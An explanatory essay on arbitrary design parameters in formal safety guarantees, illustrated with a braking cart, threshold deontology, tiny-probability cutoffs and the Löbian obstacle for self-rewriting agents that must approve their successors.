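# Arbitrary design parameters in formal safety guarantees and whether they matter

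## What a formal safety guarantee is and where free parameters enter it

A formal safety guarantee is a theorem stating that a system will not do some specified bad thing as long as certain assumptions hold. Engineers prove such theorems about aircraft controllers, drones and medical-device software. Some researchers want the same for AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes several programmes that aim to build systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a known probability. Many of these theorems contain a value, such as a time limit or a probability, that the theorem does not determine and the designer has to choose. Often the designer has no decisive reason to pick one value over nearby ones. Whether this is a defect depends on what the value does in the theorem.

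In a simple example, a cart starts at rest on a straight track, 99 metres from the end. Once a second, a controller raises the cart's speed by 1 metre per second, lowers it by 1 or leaves it unchanged, up to a top speed of 4, and the cart then travels at the new speed for one second. The controller goes as fast as it can, but makes a move only if it can find a plan, starting with that move, that keeps the cart on the track for N seconds. It is then easy to prove the theorem that every move the controller makes starts at least one N-second plan that keeps the cart on the track.

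With N = 3, the cart reaches top speed and is still holding it 9 metres from the end. Another second at 4 metres per second, followed by braking to 3 and then 2, would cover 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 metres. That just fits, so the controller keeps the cart at top speed for another second. Now 5 metres remain, but even the hardest braking covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the cart runs off the end.

N sets both the length of the plan the program looks for and how far ahead the guarantee extends. The theorem was true throughout, but three seconds was too short for a cart that takes longer than that to stop.

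### The parts of a guarantee

A formal safety guarantee is a conditional statement that if certain assumptions hold, a given system has a given property in a given model of the world. For the cart, the system is the control program, the model is the rule linking speed to position, and the property is staying on the track. The assumptions are that the brakes always work and that the sensors report the true position. N is a free parameter, a value the designer must supply before the theorem has a definite meaning. N is part of the program, but a free parameter can also be part of the property, such as the number of seconds the cart must stay on the track, or part of the model.

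Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make a similar division for AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They require a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, a procedure that produces the proof or the probability bound. In their formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in "some permissible set". They don't specify that set, so even their general definition of a guarantee has a free parameter. They want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation.

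The guarantee holds only relative to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation of how much this weakens the guarantee in the real world. If the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step and the proof covers n steps, we should expect the property to hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% for a hundred steps and about 37% for a thousand. So even if the proof covers every n in the model, the real-world bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, unless there is some reason to think the errors stop.

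Most of the free parameters that matter here are of four kinds: cutoffs, unprovable sentences, thresholds and priors. A cutoff limits a search or a stretch of time. Examples are the cart's N, the greatest length of proof that a program will search for, and the number of execution steps that a software checker explores. A designer can put an unprovable sentence in front of an axiom as a guard, so that a theory can use the axiom in each particular case but cannot prove that it always applies. Many different sentences would serve this purpose. A threshold sets a limit on a scale, such as how large a change to its input a classifier must tolerate, how probable harm must be before a system refuses to act, or how often a probabilistic guarantee may fail. A prior is the weight that a system gives to each hypothesis, or candidate model of the world, before it has seen any evidence.

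### Three different promises

Write Safe(N) for "the cart never leaves the track when the controller plans N seconds ahead". A theorem could promise any of these:

- Safe(N) for every N. This is a uniform guarantee.
- There is a bound N₀ such that Safe(N) for every N from N₀ upwards. This is an eventual guarantee, and the theorem may or may not reveal what N₀ is.
- Safe(3). This is a value-specific guarantee.

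The cart illustrates all of them. If it starts 100 metres from the end instead of 99, N = 3 works, because the cart is still 6 metres from the end when it arrives at top speed, and it needs exactly 6 metres to stop. Safe(3) is therefore a theorem about the 100-metre run, and anyone can check it by stepping through the motion second by second. It fails if the track is a metre shorter.

The eventual guarantee has a bound of 4 for every starting distance. If N is at least 4, every move the controller makes leaves room for at least three more seconds of braking. Braking from top speed, the cart covers 3, 2 and 1 metres in those seconds and then stops, so any plan that passes the check leaves room for a full stop. A cart that can stop in time will have an acceptable move in every later second.

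To get a guarantee that holds for every N, the designer has to change the rule so that a plan counts only if it ends with the cart at rest. Once the controller has made the first move of such a plan, the rest of the plan plus one extra second of standing still is again a plan of length N that ends at rest. A first plan also exists, because the cart starts at rest and can stay there. This argument works for every N, so the value of N no longer affects whether the cart stays on the track, but it still affects performance. At N = 1 the cart never sets off, at N = 3 it never exceeds 2 metres per second, and it needs N = 5 to reach top speed.

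Legat, Tabuada and Jungers (2018), in *Computing controlled invariant sets for hybrid systems with applications to model-predictive control*, simulated a truck pulling one trailer, a more realistic version of this cart. The truck must travel as far as possible in 60 seconds, and halfway through, the speed limit drops from 35 to 15.6 metres per second. When the controller planned 9.2 seconds ahead or less, it reached a state from which no permitted acceleration would keep the truck within its limits. They then computed a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states from which some permitted action always leads to another state in the set. For the cart, this is the set of positions and speeds from which full braking stops it in time. Once they required the truck to stay in that set, how far ahead the controller planned made no difference to safety, and three time steps (1.2 seconds)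 were enough.

A controller that succeeds at one horizon N can fail at a longer one. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023), a survey of controllers that re-plan at every step, warns that a stable system (roughly, one that settles at its target) may become unstable when the designer increases the horizon. An eventual guarantee rules out such failures beyond N₀, which a successful test at N = 20 cannot do.

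The order of the quantifiers also matters when a guarantee involves a second quantity. If the cart's top speed is v instead of 4, the same argument gives a bound of N₀ = v, so for every top speed there is a look-ahead that is long enough, but no single look-ahead is long enough for every top speed. Published theorems can have a similar limitation. In *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) study a controller that puts an extra weight λ on the cost of the last part of its plan. They prove that any state which the controller could steer near the target within its horizon lies in a region of certified stability once λ is large enough. This is an eventual guarantee in λ, but how large λ must be may depend on where the system starts.

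Designers sometimes have good reason to keep a finite horizon. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) check fallback manoeuvres for robots by simulating each one over a fixed time T, and they state that this check alone does not establish safety for all future time. A robot among pedestrians learns of obstacles only as its sensors detect them, so proving it safe for all future time would require strong assumptions about surroundings it has not yet seen. A better proof would not remove T in that case, because the robot would still lack information about those surroundings.

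### The logic of proofs about proofs

Some guarantees concern programs that search for proofs, and understanding them takes a little mathematical logic. A theory is a set of axioms together with everything provable from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction means that a formula holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is much stronger, and mathematicians can formalise most of mathematics in it.

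A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. Users of proofs want soundness. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that departs from a default action only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. The reason to trust such an agent is a belief that the theorems of its theory are true.

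Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes two similar expressions, "PA ⊢ φ" and "□φ". The first is a claim, made from outside PA, that a PA proof of the sentence φ exists. Because proofs can be coded as numbers, arithmetic also contains a sentence expressing that some number encodes a PA proof of φ. Logicians abbreviate that sentence as □φ, and it can appear as a line in PA's own proofs. With ⊥ standing for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent.

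Two theorems limit what a theory can prove about itself. Both apply to any theory T that includes PA and whose axioms a computer can recognise. □ now means provability in T.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem: for any sentence φ, if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

So a proof that T is consistent has to use something outside T. A stronger theory may prove it, but as the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out for ZFC, this would hardly reassure anyone who doubted the original theory. Gödel's theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. If PA is sound, then adding the false axiom □⊥, "PA proves a contradiction", makes an unsound theory. That theory is still consistent, because otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

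By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if φ has a PA proof, then φ" only for those φ that it already proves. This is more surprising than Gödel's theorem, because the statement looks like a modest expression of confidence in PA, and one would expect PA to prove it for every φ. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives Gödel's theorem, since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥. Löb's theorem is also why an agent that reasons in T has trouble approving a successor that reasons in T.

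If PA is consistent, it can prove each instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. For example, let c(n) be the sentence "the number n does not encode a PA proof of ⊥". PA proves c(0), c(1), c(2) and so on, each by a routine calculation, but it does not prove "for every n, c(n)", because that sentence is ¬□⊥. Sentences like this make the guards described above possible, because PA can prove that a guard clears for any particular number but not that it always clears.

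That last sentence is a Π1 sentence, which means it has the form "for every n, ψ(n)", where a bounded calculation settles ψ(n) for each given n. Many safety properties have this form. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* gives the example "the world is not destroyed before time t", for every t. This is Π1 if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen before any given time.

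Π1 sentences are useful because a finite calculation can show that a false one is false. If the world is destroyed, for example, this has happened by some definite time t, and a finite calculation confirms it. PA can carry out that calculation, so a theory that contains PA and proves a false Π1 sentence also proves the counterexample, which makes it inconsistent. The user therefore only has to assume consistency to trust a guarantee that something never happens. Consistency is not enough for a guarantee that something will eventually happen, such as the cart's arrival. The unsound theory above proves a false sentence of this kind: that there exists a number encoding a PA proof of ⊥.

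### Prior and posterior

When nobody knows which model of the world is right, a system can assign probabilities to several hypotheses and update them as evidence comes in. A hypothesis's probability before the evidence is its prior, and its probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior by multiplying the prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then dividing by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. Suppose the cart's brakes fail once in 100 stops if they are sound and once in 5 if they are worn. If "worn" has a prior of 10% and the brakes fail once, its posterior is (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01), or about 69%. With a prior of 1%, it would be about 17%, so a rule that takes the cart out of service at 50% would remove it under the 10% prior but not under the 1% prior. After a second failure in a row, the posteriors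 are about 98% and 80%, and the cart is taken out of service under either prior.

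## When a choice counts as arbitrary and whether that is an objection

Suppose a rule takes the cart out of service when the probability of "worn brakes" reaches 50%. Critics can ask why the threshold isn't 49% or 52%. They can ask the same about nearly every free parameter, and they often treat the lack of an answer as a flaw in the guarantee. People call several different things arbitrary, so we need to define the word before we can tell when the lack of an answer is a flaw.

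A setting v of a free parameter counts as arbitrary here if, for some other permitted value w, no available reason favours v over w. A reason is anything that counts in favour of one value over another, including safety, cost, speed and ease of comparison with other people's results. It is available if the designer already has it or could get it by an investigation worth the trouble.

By this definition, a value is arbitrary only relative to particular alternatives. The cart's controller that always plans to come to rest needs an N of at least 5 to reach top speed, which is a reason to prefer 5 to 4, but every N from 5 upwards produces the same motion. If the program tries all three moves at every second, it has to examine 3ᴺ plans, which is 59,049 at N = 10 and 177,147 at N = 11. A processor that can examine 100,000 plans in the time available therefore limits N to 10. If that processor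 has no other work to do, setting N to 7 is arbitrary relative to 6 or 8, but not relative to 3 or 12.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser supplied the usual vocabulary for arbitrary choices in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition: people choose among options when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". When they have no such differences in preference, they pick. In a typical case, a supermarket shopper who wants soup has a good reason to take a tin, but no reason to take one identical tin over another. Sunstein considers picking easier and simpler than choosing, and thinks government officials are sometimes right to pick.

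In *The Concept of Picking*, Peter Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch and from tossing a coin, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Someone who chooses must give a reason for taking that option over the others, while someone who picks need only show that the options are equally good and that taking one is better than taking none. The designer who sets N to 7 can justify the pick by showing that the cart moves identically for every N from 5 to 10 and that the program cannot run without some N. Designers often do both, choosing the range for a reason and then picking a value inside it.

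### Conventions, unknown facts, value judgements and vague boundaries

Driving on the left is no safer than driving on the right, so a country writing its first traffic rules can pick either side. Once everyone else keeps left, each driver has a good reason to keep left too. A convention is therefore arbitrary only for those who set it up. Similarly, if researchers all report their results at one parameter value, a newcomer has a reason to use it too, but that reason has nothing to do with whether the value is large enough to keep people safe.

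An unknown fact has a right answer that nobody has found yet. A designer who sets N to 3 without measuring the cart's braking distance is guessing, and the guess can be wrong, unlike a choice between two identical tins. The bound N₀ in an eventual guarantee is often an unknown fact. The usual remedy is to find out. If nobody can find out in time, the setting is arbitrary under the definition above, because no reason for it is available. It is also dangerous, because some of the permitted values are unsafe.

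People who make a value judgement have reasons, which others may reject. Suppose a hospital tolerates one pump failure in a million treatments and a manufacturer would accept one in ten thousand. They disagree about how much safety is worth, and each can argue its case. But calling a number a judgement does not show that there are reasons for it. In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis objects that judgement needs considerations "capable of resolving the issue".

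A vague boundary has clear cases on either side but no sharp line between them. Red shades into orange, for example, so anyone sorting paints into red and orange must draw the line somewhere among the borderline shades. The exact place is arbitrary, but drawing the line through the middle of the clear reds would be a mistake. Ellis describes this as an arbitrary point within a non-arbitrary range, and the description also fits N = 7.

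### The objection, premise by premise

The objection to a guarantee that contains an arbitrary value has three premises:

1. No available reason favours this value over its near neighbours.
2. The verdict "safe" turns on the value, so that a nearby value would reverse it.
3. A verdict that turns on an unsupported choice gives no assurance.

If all three are true, the guarantee gives no assurance.

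Premise 1 is often true, but there can still be good reasons to prefer some values to others. There is little reason to set a speed limit at 50 rather than 51, or at 51 rather than 52, but a town has clear reasons to prefer 50 to 90, because differences too slight to argue about individually add up to a large one. Likewise, showing that nothing favours N = 7 over N = 8 does not show that N = 3 would have been just as good.

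Premise 2 is false for any uniform guarantee, and for any eventual guarantee once the value is above the bound. It can be true for a value-specific guarantee, but when the verdict is about what will actually happen, premises 1 and 2 usually cannot both be true. If N = 3 sends the cart off the track and N = 4 keeps it on, that is a decisive reason to prefer 4, so the choice between them is not arbitrary.

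Both premises can be true if nobody knows which value is needed, and in that case premise 3 is also true. A theorem about three-second plans gives no assurance that the cart will stay on the track if we don't know whether three seconds are enough.

The premises can also both be true when safety is a matter of degree. Suppose the owner of the cart will run it only if its chance of crashing in a year is at most 1%, and an engineer proves that the chance is exactly 1.05%. The cart fails, but it would have passed with a limit of 1.1%, and the owner has no good reason to prefer either limit. Premise 3 is false here, because the engineer's theorem is equally informative whichever limit the owner adopts. The arbitrary step comes afterwards, when the owner applies a limit to decide whether to run the cart, and anyone who knows the figure can apply a different one. The owner cannot avoid that step,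 because the only options are to run the cart or not.

There can also be a good reason to have a fixed limit even if there is no good reason for its exact value. If the owner raises the limit by a tenth whenever the increase seems too small to matter, it goes from 1% to 1.1%, then 1.21%, and is above 10% after 25 increases. Keeping the limit at 1% prevents this, as would keeping it at 1.1%.

### How many lives justify a killing

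Moral philosophers have argued about a similar number for more than thirty years. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing or torturing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would lead to better results. If this rule has no exceptions, nobody may torture one person to save a million from a hidden bomb, which many people find impossible to accept. Threshold deontologists such as Michael Moore hold that the prohibition stops applying when enough is at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Larry Alexander, 2000) describes Moore's view as being that one may not kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but that at some number of lives the killing becomes permissible and perhaps mandatory.

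The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* ranks justifying where the threshold lies first among the theoretical difficulties of threshold deontology, the view that moral prohibitions give way when enough is at stake. For example, why should the threshold for torture be a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand?

Ellis, whose argument first appeared in 1992, put the difficulty in the form of a contradiction. Terrorists threaten to kill n hostages unless you murder someone. Threshold deontologists think the murder is wrong when n is 1 and permissible when n is 400. They then seem committed to four claims:

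- There is a number at which the murder stops being wrong.
- Nobody can specify that number except arbitrarily.
- That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
- The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

These cannot all be true. Ellis defends the second by arguing that the two considerations have no common measure. For a deontologist, the wrongness of murder does not come from its results, whereas the case for committing it rests entirely on results. The considerations are easier to compare when a driver breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. Speed limits exist to reduce the risk to life and limb, and the patient's life is also at risk, so people who disagree about how much speeding the emergency excuses at least know what they are arguing about.

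Many philosophers reply that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of baldness. Ellis grants that the act becomes less wrong by degrees, but points out that placing the change roughly between 50 and 60 hostages requires a reason just as much as placing it at 57. Wide agreement about the clear cases fixes the range for colours, but it can't do so in morality, because a person must be able to ask whether everyone around them is mistaken.

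Some defenders of thresholds still appeal to agreement. They see threshold deontology as an attempt to organise common-sense morality, so they treat people's considered judgements as the right evidence about where the threshold lies. Perhaps people think that both killing and refusing to kill are permissible within some range, and that killing is prohibited below it and required above it. Those judgements would explain where the range comes from, but they would also let the threshold differ between societies. In a later paper, Alexander said that even if almost everyone's intuition put the threshold at 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that intuition should decide the matter.

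*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) responds to Alexander's charge that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary" by arguing that the more stringent of two conflicting obligations prevails. If so, the theory needs no added number, because the threshold is the point where the duty to rescue becomes stronger than the duty not to kill. But finding that point requires a way to compare the two duties, which Ellis says deontologists lack. If they had one, their theory might turn into a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong, the view may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism (the theory that acts are right or wrong because of their results) that gives extra weight to what the agent does personally.

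Even if someone did supply a number, Alexander argues that it would have strange effects on cases close to it. Suppose torturing one innocent person is permitted only if it would save at least 100 lives. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages, and the police begin to torture his innocent mother. He reveals where one hostage is, which leaves only 99 at risk, so the police have to stop. In a second case, there are only 99 hostages in the blast area from the start. The police lure a man in a wheelchair into it, which brings the total to 100, and then torture the mother to save them all.

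Defenders can reasonably answer the first case by counting the lives that the whole course of action will save instead of the lives at risk at each moment. The second case is harder to answer. They can say that luring the man is a further wrong, and that saving 100 lives justifies only one wrong. But the police have a motive to endanger another person only because the rule has a fixed threshold and they know what it is.

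The replies give a good reason to have a threshold, since without one the prohibition either holds whatever the consequences or disappears, but they don't support a particular number. Ellis thinks we should accept this and treat moral requirements much like the law. Legislators who need a cutoff use the purpose of the law to find a range, then pick an arbitrary point inside it. On this account, an arbitrary point does no harm as long as there is a reason for the range. Designers of safety systems are often better placed than moral philosophers to give that reason, because they can say what a look-ahead or a failure rate is for.

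### Ignoring very small probabilities

Decision theorists disagree about whether a person may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, a cutoff closer to the ones in safety engineering. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, begin with someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and reducing the probability by a tenth of a percent. Each exchange looks worthwhile. After 50,000 of them, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, and its owner dies that night.

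Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A timid theory sometimes lets a person refuse a slightly lower probability of winning, however much larger the prize would be. A reckless theory requires them to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something vast. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

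Ignoring small probabilities is a way of being timid. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, and Smith (2014) and Monton (2019) have defended it more recently. The simple version leaves out any outcome whose probability is below a cutoff, so the answer depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million and someone is offered an even chance of ten more happy years. If we distinguish two million equally likely ways those years could go, each has a probability of one in four million. Every good outcome then falls below the cutoff, and the offer seems worthless.

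Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at each end, up to a total probability equal to the cutoff, except to break ties. How finely one divides the ten happy years no longer matters, but the cutoff still does. With a cutoff of one in a million, and no limit on how valuable extra years can be, the person accepts 13,808 of the devil's exchanges and refuses the next, when the chance of living is barely one in a million. With a cutoff of 1%, they would stop after 4,602 exchanges, when the chance of living is barely 1%, and they would also disregard a 1-in-200 risk of dying in an operation. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no cutoff seems to rule out all the objectionable gambles and no others.

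The results are worse when the outcomes are harms. With the same one-in-a-million cutoff, the repaired rule counts a billion deaths with a probability just below the cutoff as better than a bruise with a probability just above it. An engineer could satisfy such a rule by making an accident slightly rarer and far more destructive. Premise 2 of the objection is plainly true here, and premise 3 is hard to resist, because the rule treats two almost equal probabilities completely differently and the difference may be a billion lives. In contrast, when the owner of the cart moved the limit from 1% to 1.1%, the change could only affect whether a cart with a risk of about 1% went out.

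Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague cutoff might help, because it is also vague which gambles are objectionable, but they do not develop the idea. Putting an upper limit on how good an outcome can be also stops the exchanges, but the designer has to set that limit, so there is still a free parameter.

Having no cutoff or limit also causes problems. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a reckless attitude to harm. On this view, for every bad outcome, there is a tiny chance of an extreme disaster that is even worse, so people should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of disaster very slightly. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless people will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward. A defender of cutoffs can therefore argue, as a threshold deontologist can, that living without a cutoff is at least as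 hard as living with an arbitrary one. This is a reason to have a cutoff, but it does not help anyone decide where to put it.

Some conclusions may not depend on the cutoff. Longtermists hold that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future, and critics suspect that this view relies on tiny probabilities of enormous value. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes Petra Kosonen's argument that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. If Kosonen is right, people can argue about longtermism without first agreeing on whether to ignore small probabilities.

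### Three questions to ask about a parameter

The first question is whether the guarantee still holds when the parameter's value changes. If it doesn't, the next question is how much depends on being on the right side of the threshold. The stakes may be as small as a cart left idle for a day or as large as a billion lives.

Whether an arbitrary value is objectionable depends partly on whether someone can gain by setting it or by knowing it. The police in Alexander's second case gain by knowing that the threshold is 100. A manufacturer whose cart has a 1.05% chance of crashing gains if it can set the limit after seeing that result. An arbitrary value is easy to move because nobody has a strong argument against moving it a little. Nobody gains, by contrast, when N goes from 7 to 8 in the controller that plans to come to rest.

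An arbitrary value can stand in for an unstated claim about the world or about acceptable risk. A designer who sets N to 3 in the original controller is in effect claiming that the cart can stop within three seconds. A system that ignores any risk below one in a million each time it acts can still have as much as a 63% chance of causing at least one accident over a million actions, if the risks are independent (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Its designer is assuming either that the system will act far less often or that a 63% chance is acceptable. Other people can check the first assumption and argue about the second only if the designer states them.

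## Unprovable sentences in agents that trust their successors

If an AI system can rewrite its own code, a safety guarantee is of little use unless it also covers later versions. One proposal lets the system change its code only if it can prove that the new version will do at least as well as some safe default. Gödel's and Löb's theorems are obstacles to this. The best-known repair uses a guard sentence, which the agent can prove for each particular number but not in general. Many sentences could serve as the guard, so the designer has to pick one.

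### Why an agent cannot approve a copy of itself

Fallenstein and Soares study an agent with a fallback policy, which supplies a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A second component, the suggester, looks for better actions. Because the suggester isn't fully trusted, it must prove in a theory T, such as ZFC, that each suggested action has at least as high an expected utility (the average value of the possible results, weighted by their probability) as the default. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action if it isn't. As long as T's theorems are true, the agent does at least as well as its default, however bad the suggestions are.

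Now suppose the suggested action is to install a new agent of the same design, with its own suggester, its own fallback policy and a theory T′. To approve it, the old agent needs a proof in T that the new agent will do at least as well as the old default. The natural proof has four steps:

1. The new fallback policy does at least as well as the old default. Assume that T proves this.
2. Whatever the new agent observes, it either takes its fallback action or has checked a T′ proof that some other action is at least as good. T can prove this from the new agent's code.
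3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback action, then it is.
4. So the new agent does at least as well as its own fallback policy, and therefore at least as well as the old default.

Step 3 assumes that T′ is sound, at least for sentences of this kind. People who trust ZFC readily assume this when T′ is ZFC. But if T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ" only if it already proves φ. Here φ is "this action is at least as good as the fallback action". T would therefore have to prove that every available action is at least as good as the fallback action, which would make the new fallback policy the worst policy possible. An agent that uses ZFC therefore cannot complete step 3 and rejects even an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

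Adding step 3 to T as an axiom makes T inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares use a small example to show that this matters in practice. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. If it trusts its own future proofs, it can argue that waiting does no harm, because its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. It waits, and the same argument applies at every later moment, so it never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox.

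An agent using ZFC cannot complete that argument, so it presses the button if that is its default. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents a bad decision here, and a good repair must let agents approve sensible successors without letting them delay forever.

### A tower with seven rewrites

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can carry out step 3 for a successor using T₆, which can do the same for a successor using T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, every action determines which program makes the next decision, so leaving the code unchanged also counts as a rewrite, and seven rewrites cover only the next seven decisions.

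Fallenstein and Soares offer 7 only as an example. It is arbitrary by the definition above, because nothing favours 7 over 8, and anyone who wants the agent to keep working has a reason to prefer 8. The larger number needs no new kind of assumption either, because logicians can prove every theory in the tower consistent if they assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, a standard hypothesis about very large infinite sets. The designer could just as well start at a billion. The right number depends on how many rewrites the system will need, an unknown of the same kind that made N = 3 dangerous for the cart.

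An infinite starting point does not remove the limit. Ordinals extend the counting numbers into the infinite, and ω is the first infinite ordinal. A theory T_ω that trusts every finite Tₙ is easy to define, but the first successor has to use some particular Tₙ, so the agent still has to pick a finite number, one step later. Any other starting ordinal also allows only finitely many successors, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

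### Guard sentences

A tower of theories runs out because it has a lowest theory. The alternative is to number the theories upwards, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on forever. Here, Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ if, for every sentence φ, Tₙ has the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ".

Unfortunately, all these theories are inconsistent. Their definition is circular, since each theory refers to the next, but *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin, with contributions from Fallenstein, that any two sequences satisfying such a definition have the same theorems. The definition is satisfied when every theory proves every sentence, because if T₁ proves everything, T₀'s axioms turn each of those theorems into a theorem of T₀. Every sequence that satisfies the definition therefore consists of theories that prove every sentence.

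Yudkowsky and Herreshoff put a condition in front of the axiom. In their version, Tₙ consists of PA and, for every formula φ,

ψ(n) → for all x, (Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x) → φ(x)).

The guard ψ(n) is the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice.

A routine calculation in PA checks ψ(n) for any particular n. If ZF is consistent, every ψ(n) is true, so each Tₙ proves its own guard and can trust Tₙ₊₁. But the statement "for every n, ψ(n)" means that ZF is consistent. If PA proved it, ZF would prove it too, because ZF proves everything that PA proves, and by Gödel's theorem ZF would then be inconsistent.

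The guard keeps the theories consistent, but T₀ then proves that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, suppose we add to every theory in the sequence the assumption that all the guards clear. The guards then make no difference, so we get the same contradiction as in the unguarded sequence. T₀ therefore refutes the assumption, which means it proves ZF inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, T₀ is a consistent theory with a false theorem, so it has only nonstandard models. Every structure that satisfies its axioms contains extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest, and one of these extra numbers encodes the supposed contradiction in ZF.

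How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. T₀ is consistent, so the Π1 sentences it proves, such as "the world is never destroyed", are still true. But T₀ also proves that a program that checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and presses the button when it finds a ZF contradiction, will press the button, which it never will. If the guard were about some other theory, T₀ would prove that theory inconsistent instead, so in this version the designer's choice of guard also determines a false belief the agent will hold.

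### The sound version

Fallenstein describes a sequence, found with Paul Christiano, that avoids the false belief by asking for less. Writing Con(T) for "T is consistent", they define

Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)),

with ψ(n) now referring to ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves its guard and hence that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. These theories are also sound. The only axiom of Tₙ beyond PA is true, because Tₙ₊₁ really is consistent.

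The drawback is that trust now extends only to Π1 sentences. PA can prove that a consistent theory containing PA proves no false Π1 sentence. So if T₁ proves that the world is never destroyed, T₀ can derive that it never is. But if T₁ proves that somebody will eventually press the button, T₀ cannot rule out that T₁ is consistent but wrong. This limit also blocks the procrastination paradox, because the argument for waiting depends on trusting a proof that somebody will eventually press the button.

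Successors lose very little mathematical strength. Each Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, plus Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. Logicians commonly measure a theory's strength by an ordinal. From one theory to the next, this ordinal can stay the same or fall, but it cannot keep falling forever, so from some n₀ onwards it is constant. The proof guarantees that n₀ exists but doesn't show how large it is.

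### If ZFC were inconsistent

The guard seems to make the agent's safety depend on the consistency of ZFC. To test this, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that the number 3 is the first to encode a contradiction. (A real proof would have a vastly larger number.) PA can then prove that ψ(3) is false, so the extra axiom of T₃ has no effect. The sequence becomes:

- T₃ = PA
- T₂ = PA + Con(PA)
- T₁ = PA + Con(T₂)
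- T₀ = PA + Con(T₁)

An agent that starts with T₀ can make three rewrites before it gets stuck, compared with seven in the earlier tower. In general, if the first contradiction is at n, the endless chain shrinks to a finite tower of height n. The agent would lose the ability to approve successors, but every theory in the tower is still sound if PA is, so nothing the agent had already proved would become false.

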